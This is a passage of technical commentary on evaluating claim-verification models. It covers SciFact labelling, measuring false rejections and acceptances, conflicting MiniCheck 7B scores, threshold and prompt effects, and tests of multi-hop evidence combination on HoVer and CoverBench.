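In *Fact or Fiction*, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) built SciFact from citation sentences, in which one paper describes a finding of another. Annotators rewrote each sentence as up to three short claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract. Other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract and labeled it "supports", "refutes" or "no information". Refuted claims were scarce because cited papers normally back the sentences that cite them, so an expert wrote negated versions of existing claims, avoiding giveaway words such as "not". SciFact contains 1,409 claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts.

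| Part | Supported | No information | Refuted | "Not supported" after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 332 | 304 | 173 | 477 of 809 (59%) |
| Development | 124 | 112 | 64 | 176 of 300 (59%) |
| Test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 of 300 (67%) |

The labels of the test part are not public, so most outside researchers use the other two.

Merging "refuted" with "no information" gives full credit to a verifier that takes a refuted claim for an unmentioned one. The two kinds of claim also test different skills. A refuted claim usually reverses a finding that the abstract reports, while a no-information claim concerns something the abstract leaves out. If a verifier accepts 25 of the 64 refuted claims in the development part and 5 of the 112 no-information claims, its false acceptance rate is 17% overall but 39% on the refuted claims. A tester should keep all three labels in the data and merge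 them only to calculate the final score.

Over-caution can be measured only on the 124 supported claims. If a verifier's underlying false rejection rate is 30%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences between verifiers mean little.

The tester also has to choose which document to pair with each claim. In the original task, a system searches the whole collection. *SciFact-Open* (2022), which extends the task to a larger collection, treats every abstract without evidence for a claim as "not enough info". A random abstract would therefore be a valid negative example, but a very easy one. The cited abstract is a better choice because it is at least about the right subject.

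### When a rejection is over-cautious

SciFact counts a claim as supported if a domain expert could reasonably judge that the evidence sentences imply it, so the expert may use background knowledge. Wadden and colleagues give the example of a claim that patients with coronavirus responded well to the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir. The abstract reports only that viral loads fell significantly after treatment. An expert knows that a falling viral load is a good sign, so a verifier that rejects the claim is over-cautious by SciFact's standard.

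The closed-world rule does not settle such cases, since it requires support for every subclaim but does not specify how much background knowledge a reader may use. A workable rule is to allow knowledge that explains what the document reports, such as what a falling viral load means, but not knowledge that adds a new fact about the subject. If the claim also gave the dose and the abstract did not, the verifier should reject the claim even if every specialist knew the usual dose.

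Rejection is also right when the evidence is outside the abstract, because the verifier sees only the abstract. Annotators found evidence in only 63% of the cited abstracts. Many of the remaining claims are probably true and supported in the body of the article.

The 1,000 Genomes claim, Rao and Callison-Burch's example of over-caution, is harder to judge. The full claim is that the project makes it possible to map genetic variation that includes rare variants with larger penetrance effects than common ones. (Penetrance is the share of people with a variant who show the associated trait.) The claim is labeled "supported", and the abstract discusses common and rare variants, but the verifier rejected the claim on the grounds that the abstract doesn't mention the number of genomes.

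According to the label, this rejection is an error. If the verifier treated "1,000" as a quantity to confirm, it misread a name. But the name also identifies which project the claim is about, so if the abstract never identifies the project, the closed-world rule requires rejection. This is plausible because the SciFact claim's writer worked from the citing sentence and could have included a detail that the cited abstract never mentions.

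Small edits can show what the verifier objected to.

| Edit | Correct verdict | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "1,000 Genomes project" in the claim with "genome sequencing" | supported, if the label is right about the rest | Acceptance means that the name was the obstacle. |
| Add a sentence to the abstract that identifies the project | supported | Acceptance means that the verifier needed the project named. |
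| Add the same sentence, and change "larger" to "smaller" in the claim | not supported | Acceptance means that the added sentence made the verifier accept anything. |

If the verifier still rejects the claim after the edits in the first two rows, its stated reason was not the real one, or not the only one. The comparison of penetrance may have caused the rejection. If the name caused it, someone has to read the abstract and decide whether it identifies the project. Until then, the case shouldn't count as over-caution.

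Doubtful labels are probably common enough to matter. Two annotators independently labelled 232 claim–abstract pairs, with a kappa of 0.75. If both used the three labels in roughly their overall proportions, they disagreed on about one pair in six. Seo and colleagues also found doubtful labels when they reviewed a small sample of 90 SciFact claims. The sample began with 45 supported and 45 unsupported claims, and after the review it had 42 supported, 47 unsupported and one ambiguous. At least two "supported" labels must therefore have been wrong, and a verifier that correctly rejected those claims would have looked over-cautious.

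Failure to combine evidence probably doesn't explain most false rejections on SciFact, because about 94% of the annotated pieces of evidence are a single sentence long.

### Two incompatible results for MiniCheck 7B

The published record contains two very different scores for the same verifier on SciFact.

| | Rao and colleagues | Seo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | development part | 89 claims after filtering and label correction |
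| Measure | balanced accuracy | macro F1 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 50.0 | 89.8 |
| Always answering "not supported" | 50 | about 35 |
| Another small model | 21.7 (one billion parameters, answer only) | 86.0 (Llama 3.1 8B, no examples in the prompt) |

A verifier that gives the same answer every time has a balanced accuracy of exactly 50.0. Other patterns can produce that score, such as accepting 30% of both supported and unsupported claims, but a constant answer is the simplest explanation for MiniCheck 7B's result. The published score doesn't show whether that answer was "not supported", which would make the verifier as over-cautious as possible, or "supported", which would be the opposite fault.

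The balanced accuracy of 21.7 is stranger. Guessing on 300 claims would give 50, with a standard error of about 3 points, so 21.7 is more than nine standard errors too low to be explained by a model simply knowing nothing about science. Either the model was systematically wrong, in which case reversing its answers would yield 78.3, or there was a scoring error. The same model scored 57.5 on LLM-AggreFact.

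The difference in metrics explains none of the conflict, because a verifier that always gave the same answer would score far below 50 on macro F1. The other possible explanations need checking one at a time.

Rao and colleagues merged "refutes" with "not supported", but they do not describe how they handled claims with no information. If they had accidentally swapped the labels, a good verifier would score far below 50. But a swap in the shared data would also mean that their verifier with a rationale, which scored 64.7, really scored 35.3, while a verifier that always gives the same answer would still score 50.0. A mapping error could therefore explain the score of 21.7 only if it affected that model alone. The program may instead have averaged over three labels, which would cap any verifier with two answers at 66.7. The best score they report on SciFact is 66.4, just under the cap, but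 this may be a coincidence, and their formula uses two labels.

Parsing errors could explain the score of 21.7. The answer-only model had to write YES or NO between two markers. If the program counted replies without a readable verdict as errors, the score could fall well below 50. With the model's accuracy from LLM-AggreFact, about 62% unreadable replies would be enough to produce 21.7. If the program instead converted unreadable replies to "not supported", a verifier whose replies were all unreadable would score exactly 50.0. MiniCheck 7B has its own answer format, so parsing deserves checking first. Rao and colleagues also ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes replies vary from run to run and could have added noise, but noise moves scores towards 50 and can't push them to 21.7.

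A sound verifier given an empty or wrong document would reject every claim and score 50.0. The evidence supplied can have a very large effect on scores. In the biomedical test by Deka and Singh, which includes some SciFact claims, language models that gave only a label had a macro F1 of 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with abstracts from a search, and 0.648 with the reference evidence.

Seo and colleagues filtered vague claims and near-copies out of a sample of 100 SciFact claims, which left 71. This probably made the test easier, but it can't account for the whole gap. If MiniCheck 7B were right on 90% of those 71 claims and wrong on the other 29, it would still be right on 64% overall. Correcting the labels later hardly mattered either, since MiniCheck 7B already scored 88.7 before the correction.

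MiniCheck 7B may have ranked the claims well but scored every one below the 0.5 threshold. Its verdicts would then all be "not supported", and its balanced accuracy would be 50.0.

| Possible cause | Check that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Label mapping | Label 20 claims by hand from the original files and compare them with the labels that the program used. |
| Parsing | Save the raw replies and count the unreadable ones for each label. |
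| Evidence | Print the exact input for 20 claims, then rerun the test with only the annotated evidence sentences. |
| Filtering | Run the verifier on all 300 development claims and score the claims that pass the filter separately. |
| Threshold | Save the probability behind each verdict and score the claims at several thresholds. |

The four counts of correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections should come before any of these checks, because they would show whether MiniCheck 7B gave the same answer every time, and which answer it was.

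The 89.8 is easier to believe than the 50.0. With about 80 of 89 claims right, its 95% interval runs from roughly 82% to 95%, and other models did about as well on the same claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* gives independent evidence. It tested models on 448 SciFact training claims, all either supported or refuted. Three general models of seven or eight billion parameters got 70% to 78% right, and an entailment model that compared the claim with one sentence at a time got 74% right. It would be odd if a seven-billion-parameter model trained for fact verification could not tell SciFact's claims apart at all. But nobody has published the checks, so the 14.7-point lead that Rao and colleagues report for their verifier over MiniCheck 7B is not yet good evidence that written reasons help on scientific claims.

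### How often models answer "not enough evidence"

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* also shows how differently models treat missing evidence. It combines the 448 SciFact claims with 1,587 from CliniFact, which Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*. CliniFact's claims come from the results of hypothesis tests in clinical trials, and each is linked to a scientific publication. For each claim, every model received the same five sentences, which a search had picked from the source text.

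The first three percentage columns below give recall, the share of claims with a given label that the model labelled correctly. The last three are calculated from the published counts after merging "contradict" with "not enough evidence". The entailment model's figures in the last two columns are approximate.

| Model | Support | Contradict | Not enough evidence | False rejections | False acceptances | Balanced accuracy |
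|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (DeBERTa) | 68% | 89% | 5% | 32% | 39% | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 39% | 93% | 26% | 8% | 83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 80% | 96% | 37% | 3% | 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 27% | 80% | 18% | 20% | 81 |

Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims (34%). Llama 3.1 did so for 206 of them (24%), and for 61 of the 152 contradicted claims. Mistral made the opposite mistake, answering "support" for 179 claims that lacked evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen3. After merging, the three models' balanced accuracies are within about three points of each other, but Qwen3 wrongly rejects twice as many supported claims as Mistral, and Mistral wrongly accepts over six times as many unsupported claims as Qwen3.

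The entailment model's 5% comes mostly from the rule that turned its scores into a verdict. For each of the five sentences *i*, the model gave probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The researchers weighted the first two by the sentence's relevance $R_i$, added them up, and compared only those two totals:

$$P_{\text{ent}} = \frac{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{ent}}}{\sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{ent}} + \sum_i R_i\, p_i^{\text{con}}}, \qquad P_{\text{con}} = 1 - P_{\text{ent}}$$

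The system answered "support" if $P_{\text{ent}}$ was at least 0.52 and "contradict" if $P_{\text{con}}$ was at least 0.52. It could therefore answer "not enough evidence" only when $P_{\text{ent}}$ fell between 0.48 and 0.52. The neutral probability did not affect the answer. For one CliniFact claim without enough evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remainder split 55 to 45 in favour of entailment, so the system answered "support".

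The researchers left out the neutral probability so that four irrelevant sentences could not outweigh one good one. They chose the threshold on 166 SciFact claims that all had evidence, so every answer of "not enough evidence" was an error and nothing in the tuning penalized a narrow gap. The model's recall of 5% is therefore a poor measure of its ability to detect missing evidence. A rule that answers "not enough evidence" when every sentence is mostly neutral would be a fairer test, and it could be applied to the stored probabilities without running the model again.

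The caution of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 is better established, but the benchmark has two weaknesses. All the contradicted claims come from SciFact and all those without enough evidence come from CliniFact, so an apparent effect of the label may come from the dataset instead. Some rejections may also be correct, because the search missed all the annotated evidence for about 6% of SciFact claims in tuning, and CliniFact's labels derive from trial results that the five sentences may not mention. Neither problem explains why Qwen3 rejected twice as many supported claims as Mistral on identical input.

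A rule applied to the models' verdicts can also create over-caution. One such rule accepted "support" or "contradict" only when the entailment model and the language model agreed, and otherwise answered "not enough evidence". For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, and recall on supported claims fell from 63% to 49%.

### Threshold setting or missing ability

A verifier may reject true claims because its threshold is too strict or because its scores don't separate true claims from false ones. Moving the threshold easily fixes the first problem, but with the second it only trades false rejections for false acceptances.

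A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve separates the two. It plots the share of supported claims accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of unsupported claims accepted (the false positive rate, FPR) at every possible threshold:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}, \qquad \text{BAcc} = \frac{\text{TPR} + 1 - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

Suppose a verifier gives five supported claims the scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30, and five unsupported claims the scores 0.75, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

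| Threshold | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 70 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 removes both false rejections and adds one false acceptance, so the verifier was over-cautious mainly because of its threshold. The area under the ROC curve measures how well the scores separate supported from unsupported claims, whatever the threshold. It is the share of pairs, one supported and one unsupported claim, in which the supported claim has the higher score. Here it is 21 of 25, or 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the two rejected claims had scored 0.02 and 0.01, below every unsupported claim, no threshold could have accepted both without accepting everything.

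*MiniCheck* scores each verifier at the midpoint threshold and again at a threshold tuned for each dataset on separate validation claims. The table gives average balanced accuracy on the ten original datasets of LLM-AggreFact.

| Verifier | Fixed threshold | Tuned threshold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, trained variant | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |
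| The same model without MiniCheck's synthetic training examples | 59.9 | 69.1 | 9.2 |

Tuning the threshold helps SummaC a great deal, which means that a badly placed threshold caused much of its poor result at the midpoint. Tuning does almost nothing for MiniCheck, whose remaining errors must come from claims that it ranks wrongly. In the last row, the synthetic examples added 14.8 points at the fixed threshold but only 6.0 points after tuning, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from moving scores to the correct side of 0.5.

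*MiniCheck* also reports that most verifiers return scores near the ends of their range, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. This limits how much lowering the threshold can help, because a verifier that gives a true claim a score of 0.01 will accept it only if the threshold is almost zero. None of the ten datasets is SciFact, and a threshold that suits news and chatbot answers may be wrong for abstracts. The obvious next step for MiniCheck 7B is to plot its curve on the 300 development claims, which would also test one explanation for the 50.0.

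### Moving a model along the curve with prompts

General models that write only a verdict have no obvious threshold to adjust, but changing the prompt can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3.0 Flash with the claims described earlier, some of which are false only in how they combine supported facts. They compared their ordinary prompt with four others. One gave the open-world rule (reject only what the evidence contradicts), another gave the closed-world rule, and the other two gave the same rules but told the model to list the subclaims first.

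The five prompts fell along one smooth ROC curve. From most to least permissive, they were the open-world rule with a list of subclaims, the open-world rule alone, the ordinary prompt, the closed-world rule alone, and the closed-world rule with a list. Listing the subclaims made the model more permissive under the open-world rule and stricter under the closed-world rule. The closed-world rule with a list may have produced the most rejections because each extra subclaim gives the model another chance to find something unsupported.

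Stricter prompts caught more of the false claims but also rejected more true ones. Even the strictest did not raise accuracy on the hard false claims to the level that the model reached on ordinary false claims. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompts change how cautious a model is and not how well it reasons. They also found Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same curve, at a more cautious point. On clinical trial reports, with the ordinary prompt, the two models scored as follows:

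| Model | True claims accepted | Ordinary false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 91.6% |

A developer who looked only at results on false claims would prefer Claude, but it rejects almost a quarter of true claims. For claims about charts, Claude accepted 52.6% of the true ones and GPT-5.4 55.9%, so larger models can be over-cautious too.

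The evidence that prompts move a model along its own curve is fairly strong, but the evidence that two models share a curve is weaker. Claude contributes only one point, and two models with different curves could easily meet there. Each rate also rests on about 200 claims, and sampling error alone is around 3 percentage points in each direction. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the prompting experiment on a small verifier. They did train Qwen3 8B on the hard claims, by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and report that it learned to reject more claims of every kind without reasoning better, but they give no scores for that attempt.

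A practical test for over-caution in a small verifier is to run the same claims with a permissive, an ordinary and a strict prompt, then plot true acceptances against false acceptances for each. If the permissive prompt recovers many true claims and admits few false ones, the ordinary prompt was too strict. If the test set has equal numbers of true and false claims and the permissive prompt admits about one false claim for each true claim it recovers, the verifier cannot tell those claims apart.

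### Examples in the prompt

Worked examples in a prompt can also make a model more cautious. Llama 3.1 8B accepted far fewer of Seo and colleagues' ambiguous claims when the prompt had nine examples and a stricter instruction, and most other models also accepted fewer. The table gives the acceptance rates for the four main kinds of ambiguity before and after the change. MiniCheck 7B was tested with only one prompt.

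| Model | Needs outside knowledge (32 claims) | Unclear wording (47) | Incomplete document (60) | Rounding (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5% → 65.6% | 91.3% → 60.9% | 88.1% → 66.7% | 85.7% → 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.8% → 81.2% | 83.0% → 74.5% | 80.0% → 83.3% | 93.8% → 81.2% |
| o3-mini | 81.2% → 43.8% | 76.6% → 51.1% | 81.7% → 46.7% | 100% → 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2% → 37.5% | 51.1% → 31.9% | 58.3% → 40.0% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
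| MiniCheck 7B | 59.4% | 48.9% | 63.3% | 31.2% |

Ambiguous claims have no agreed answer, so a low acceptance rate on them shows which way a model leans when the evidence is unclear, not how often it is wrong. With instructions only, Llama 3.1 8B accepted nearly everything. MiniCheck 7B, a model of similar size, accepted about half, and only 5 of the 16 claims that depended on rounding. Adding examples barely changed Qwen 2.5 32B's results, so the effect of the same examples can vary widely between models.

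On claims with clear labels, the examples mostly helped. Llama 3.1 8B's macro F1 rose from 67.2 to 73.9 on the whole corrected set, and four other sets of examples gave scores between 73.4 and 75.1. The gain did not extend to SciFact. The next table shows macro F1 before and after adding the examples, on the claims with their original labels.

| Model | Claims from LLM-AggreFact | Claims from SciFact |
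|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 71.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.8 → 83.3 | 93.3 → 89.8 |
| o3-mini | 79.2 → 83.4 | 94.4 → 92.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7 → 82.4 | 88.6 → 80.0 |

One SciFact claim is worth about 1.1 points, so the drops for GPT-4o and o3-mini amount to two or three claims and could be noise. The drop for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about eight claims. Claude was already the most cautious of these models on ambiguous claims, and the examples made it more cautious. Extra false rejections would explain its lower SciFact score, but Seo and colleagues report only macro F1 for that dataset. Testers who add examples to a prompt should count false rejections of scientific claims separately, before and after, because a better average over all datasets can hide an increase.

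## Testing whether a verifier combines evidence

A verifier may have every fact it needs and still give the wrong verdict when the answer depends on combining two facts. It then rejects a true claim because no single sentence states it, or accepts a false claim because no single sentence rules it out.

*MiniCheck* gives an example with both risks in one claim. In an interview transcript, one speaker, Lin, expects some airlines to say that weather and labor problems are outside their control. Another speaker, Trippler, blames the airlines for the labor problems but adds, "Weather, I understand." The claim that some airlines call both factors beyond their control, but experts disagree, breaks into four subclaims.

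| Subclaim | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some airlines call the weather beyond their control. | supported | Lin's remark |
| Some airlines call labor problems beyond their control. | supported | Lin's remark |
| Experts disagree about the weather. | not supported | both speakers' remarks |
| Experts disagree about labor problems. | supported | both speakers' remarks |

Trippler's words make sense only as a reply to Lin, so a verifier that can't connect the two speakers has no sound basis for judging the last two subclaims. Trippler also says "I believe those are in their control" before conceding the point about the weather. A verifier that relied on this sentence alone would accept the whole claim, which should be rejected under the closed-world rule because of the third subclaim.

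Lin's remark alone settles the first two subclaims, so the verifier doesn't need to combine evidence for them. A verifier can have the skill to check every subclaim without the skill to combine two sentences to settle one, and vice versa.

### What a sentence-by-sentence scorer misses

In its simplest form, SummaC keeps only the highest entailment score that any document sentence $s_i$ gives the claim *c*:

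$$\text{score}(c) = \max_i f(s_i, c)$$

Two short documents show how this fails in both directions. The first, about the clinic in Lund, gives the place and the illness in its first sentence and the attacks in its second. The other reads: "Twelve patients in the drug group had a severe attack. An audit later reclassified four of these attacks as mild." The scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

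| Claim | Correct label | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Highest | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma patients at a clinic in Lund had severe attacks. | supported | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.22 | not supported |
| Twelve patients in the drug group had a severe attack. | not supported | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.97 | supported |

In the first row, the entailment model is correct, since neither sentence alone entails the claim. A more accurate model would score both sentences closer to zero, and the scorer would reject the true claim more confidently. In the second row, the audit changes the count to eight, but adding a sentence to a document can never lower the maximum score, so no correction, exception or retraction elsewhere in the document can undo an acceptance.

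A verifier that reads the whole document at once computes its score from all the sentences together, so the score can depend on how they relate. This makes it possible to combine evidence but doesn't guarantee that the verifier will.

Most document-level verifiers keep only the best chunk's score, so they can't combine evidence from different chunks. ClaimVerify's documents average about 1,840 words, or roughly four chunks for MiniCheck's 770-million-parameter model. MiniCheck's developers also assume that one document is enough to support any true claim. They suggest joining several documents into one input when one isn't enough, but found no need to do so in LLM-AggreFact.

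Larger units of text do seem to help. *MiniCheck* found that SummaC performed better and ran faster when documents were split into paragraphs instead of sentences. The paper's explanation is that most claims in the benchmark need several sentences, which is doubtful given how common direct matching was in Rao and Callison-Burch's later analysis. A paragraph is also more likely to include the person "she" refers to, which could explain the gain even if few claims need two facts.

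### Deleting half of the evidence

The most direct test removes one of the two sentences needed to support a claim. A verifier that combines evidence should accept the claim when both sentences are present and reject it when either is missing. *MiniCheck* builds such items through claim-to-document generation, which starts with about 400 claims from Wikipedia and has language models write the documents.

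1. **Split the claim.** GPT-3.5 breaks the claim into single facts.
2. **Write a pair of sentences for each fact.** GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact together but not separately. A check by GPT-4 found that 6% of the final pairs failed to support their fact.
3. **Write the supporting document.** GPT-4 turns all the sentences into a short news article, with instructions not to state any conclusion that follows from them. About 5% of the articles failed a check that they mentioned every sentence.
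4. **Write documents with one sentence missing.** GPT-4 writes a new article from the same list without one sentence. It then checks whether the other half of the pair, together with the claim's other facts, still supports the fact. If so, the article is useless as a negative example and the developers discard it.
5. **Pair the documents with smaller claims.** A language model merges every possible subset of the facts into a claim of its own, and each document gets a label for each of these claims.

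One of the source claims is that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The supporting article doesn't state this capacity directly. It says in one sentence that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and in another that renovations doubled its capacity. The table shows how the labels change depending on which sentence is deleted.

| Deleted sentence | Whole claim | Only the number staying there | Only the capacity |
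|---|---|---|---|
| none | supported | supported | supported |
| Renovations doubled the capacity. | not supported | supported | not supported |
| The stadium used to hold 1,500. | not supported | supported | not supported |
| The caravan had over 5,000 members. | not supported | not supported | supported |

Each claim is supported by some documents and not by others, so a verifier can't infer the label from the claim's wording alone. A claim with two facts rests on four sentences, which give one complete document and four documents that are each missing one sentence. Pairing each of these five documents with three claims gives 15 items before filtering, of which 7 are supported and 8 are not.

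The check in step 4 matters most for anyone who copies the method. In 53% of the articles with a missing sentence, the remaining text still supported the claim. Without the check, these cases would have been wrongly labeled unsupported, and a verifier that judged them correctly would have appeared unable to combine evidence.

The developers set aside about 2,000 of these claim-to-document items and tested five earlier verifiers on them: both SummaC variants, AlignScore, a question-answering checker called QAFactEval, and a Flan-T5 model trained on 163,000 ordinary entailment examples. They also trained the same Flan-T5 model on only 7,000 examples from a related procedure, which deletes sentences from real news articles. This model beat all five without having trained on any claim-to-document items. AlignScore came closest among the four specialized checkers. Another comparison model, trained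 on false claims that GPT-4 made by editing true summaries, scored below chance on the claim-to-document items.

The ranking is informative, but the paper plots the scores without printing them, so the size of the gap is not available. The winning model also had an advantage, since GPT-4 helped build both its training examples and the test. When three of the developers reread 40 training items of this kind, the automatic labels matched their agreed verdicts only 80% of the time. If the test labels are equally noisy, a verifier that judged every item correctly would score only about 80.

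Some pairs also test arithmetic. The stadium example requires doubling 1,500, and one of the example pairs in GPT-4's instructions requires taking 5% of a crowd of 20,000. A verifier that fails on these may have connected the sentences but got the calculation wrong. Pairs linked only by a shared person, place or event avoid this problem.

A tester should score each claim's two versions, one with the complete document and one with a sentence missing, as a pair. Suppose a verifier accepts 70% of the claims when the document is complete and rejects 70% of them when a sentence is missing. The share of claims it gets right both times could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, and only this share measures how often the verdict depended on the missing sentence. A verifier that rejected every claim would score 100% on the incomplete documents but get no pair right.

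### Claims that need several documents

Multi-hop benchmarks test whether a verifier combines evidence, using text that people wrote. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains about 26,000 claims that each take two, three or four Wikipedia articles to check, with each article counted as one hop. Crowd workers first wrote two-hop claims, then lengthened some by replacing a name with a description that another article explains. One two-hop claim concerns the racing driver Patrick Carpentier and his Ford Fusion, a car introduced for 2006. The three-hop version replaces Carpentier's name with a description of him as the rookie of the year in a 1997 racing season. A four-hop version also replaces "Ford Fusion" with a description of it as the model that another driver, Trevor Bayne, races.

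The false claims are edited versions of the true ones, made by changes such as swapping a word or name, adding a detail or negating the claim. Jiang and colleagues merged "refuted" with "not enough information" because people couldn't separate them reliably. In a check of 100 claims, a second annotator matched the majority label 63% of the time with three labels and 90% with two.

A verifier can predict some of HoVer's labels from the wording of the claims alone. A 2020 classifier that received only the claims was right 63.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% when it also had all the evidence. In the training portion, 72% of two-hop claims are supported but only 41% of four-hop claims are, so a verifier trained on HoVer could learn that long claims are usually false. The development portion has nearly equal numbers of each label at every hop count, so it is better for testing.

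#### Results by number of hops

*GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reports results for FLAN-T5-XL, a general model with three billion parameters, on the 4,000 development claims. The model received the annotated articles along with search results in one condition, and only the first five search results in the other. The error rates in the last two columns are for the search-only condition and follow from the paper's counts and precision figures.

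| Hops | Macro F1, annotated articles included | Macro F1, search results only | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6 | 73.2 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 66.8 | 61.3 | 38% | 40% |
| 4 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 45% | 36% |

Both kinds of error are more common at three or four hops than at two, as expected if the model fails to combine evidence. But some of the false rejections are a reasonable response to incomplete evidence. In Jiang and colleagues' search, the first 100 articles included everything needed for 80% of two-hop claims but only 15% of four-hop claims. Missing articles can't explain the whole decline, because the score still falls by 14 points from two hops to four when the annotated articles are included.

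Claim length is harder to rule out. Four-hop claims average 32 words or word pieces, compared with 19 for two-hop claims, so they also contain more subclaims to check. A hop count also describes how an item was built, and a reader may need a different number of documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a study of frontier models that answer questions from documents, makes this point about its own hop counts. Its models still did worst on questions with four or five hops, and all six answered every two-hop question correctly when no distracting text surrounded the evidence. On HoVer, the fact-checking system in *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025) scored highest on two-, three- and four-hop claims when it retrieved two, three and four hops of evidence respectively, so the hop labels match what the claims need, at least on average.

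Hop counts can also mislead when claims copy their sources' wording. On EX-FEVER, another multi-hop dataset, the same three-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 at two hops and 84.8 at three with the annotated articles included. Jeon and Lee attribute these scores to claims that closely follow the documents' phrasing. A verifier could do well there by matching each phrase to its source without working out how the facts connect. A tester should calculate lexical overlap for a multi-hop set before treating a high score as evidence that the verifier combines facts.

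HoVer can also be used to test verifiers by deleting part of the evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) removed one hop from the evidence for 7,978 claims and tested two verifiers. One had learned the label "not enough information" from examples with placeholder text instead of evidence, the other from examples with a missing hop. When the test evidence was placeholder text, the first verifier was always right. When a hop was missing, it never answered "not enough information" and accepted 43.1% of the claims, while the second verifier accepted 9.7%.

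A test that used only empty or placeholder evidence would have given the first verifier a perfect score. Merging the labels would also hide part of the failure, because the verifier presumably labelled the claims it didn't accept "refuted", which would count as correct. Nobody checked by hand that the remaining hops fail to support each claim, so some of the 43.1% may be correct acceptances, as the high discard rate in MiniCheck's procedure suggests. But both verifiers were tested on the same claims, so the gap between them is real.

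#### MiniCheck 7B against a large model

*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of difficulty, with 733 claims from nine datasets and documents that average 3,500 tokens (words or word pieces). Many of the false claims are wrong answers that language models gave to questions about the document, rewritten as statements. The selection favoured claims that models got wrong without the document, to avoid those a model can judge from memory. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored no better than chance, and the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a macro F1 of 68.9.

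Combining facts is one of five sources of difficulty in CoverBench, along with tables, long documents, calculation and specialist knowledge. Six of the nine source datasets involve several steps of reasoning, and all six also involve tables. A verifier that can't read a table will therefore fail on the same datasets as one that can't combine facts.

Seo and colleagues compared MiniCheck 7B with o1, a much larger reasoning model given nine worked examples in its prompt. The scores are macro F1 on the claims with corrected labels.

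| Source of the claims | MiniCheck 7B | o1 with examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 82.0 | 85.4 | 3.4 |
| SciFact | 89.8 | 93.2 | 3.4 |
| HoVer | 74.9 | 85.3 | 10.4 |
| CoverBench | 59.3 | 75.1 | 15.8 |

Another table in the same paper gives slightly different scores, with 76.8 against 87.9 on HoVer and 60.0 against 78.5 on CoverBench. The gaps there are a little larger, so the conclusion holds whichever table is right. With 281 claims from HoVer and 238 from CoverBench, each score has a standard error of around three points, so gaps of 10 to 19 points are too large to be noise.

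A larger model with examples would probably win on most tests, so it is more informative to look at how much the gap widens on HoVer and CoverBench. The HoVer gap is better evidence of aggregation failure because HoVer's claims are plain sentences about plain text. But the HoVer scores combine all hop counts and both directions of error. The filter that removed claims a reader couldn't check alone may also have changed the mix of claims. It kept 62 of a sample of 100 HoVer claims, and it might discard claims that describe a person instead of naming one. Training seems to matter as well as size, since an eight-billion-parameter model did better on both sets after training on multi-hop examples.

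### False claims made from supported facts

The false claims that Liu and colleagues built from supported facts test combination from the other side. The claims rest on a contrast between two procedures that a verifier might follow. Let *E* be the set of pieces of evidence and $\mathcal{C}(c)$ the set of subclaims in the claim *c*. The closed-world rule is

$$\text{accept } c \iff \forall\, c_i \in \mathcal{C}(c)\ \ \exists\, S_i \subseteq E:\ S_i \models c_i$$

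Here $S_i \models c_i$ means that the pieces of evidence in $S_i$, taken together, entail the subclaim. The alternative looks only at the most prominent subclaim, $c^*$, which is the one that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly:

$$\text{accept } c \iff \exists\, e \in E:\ e \models c^*$$

A verifier can take a shortcut by checking only the prominent part of a claim and, like a sentence-by-sentence scorer, using one piece of evidence instead of the full set. This gives a different verdict from checking every part only when the prominent part is true and another part is false, which is rare in ordinary test sets.

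To write such claims, Liu and colleagues have GPT-5-mini build a graph with three layers from a true claim and its source.

- The **observations** are five facts that the source states directly.
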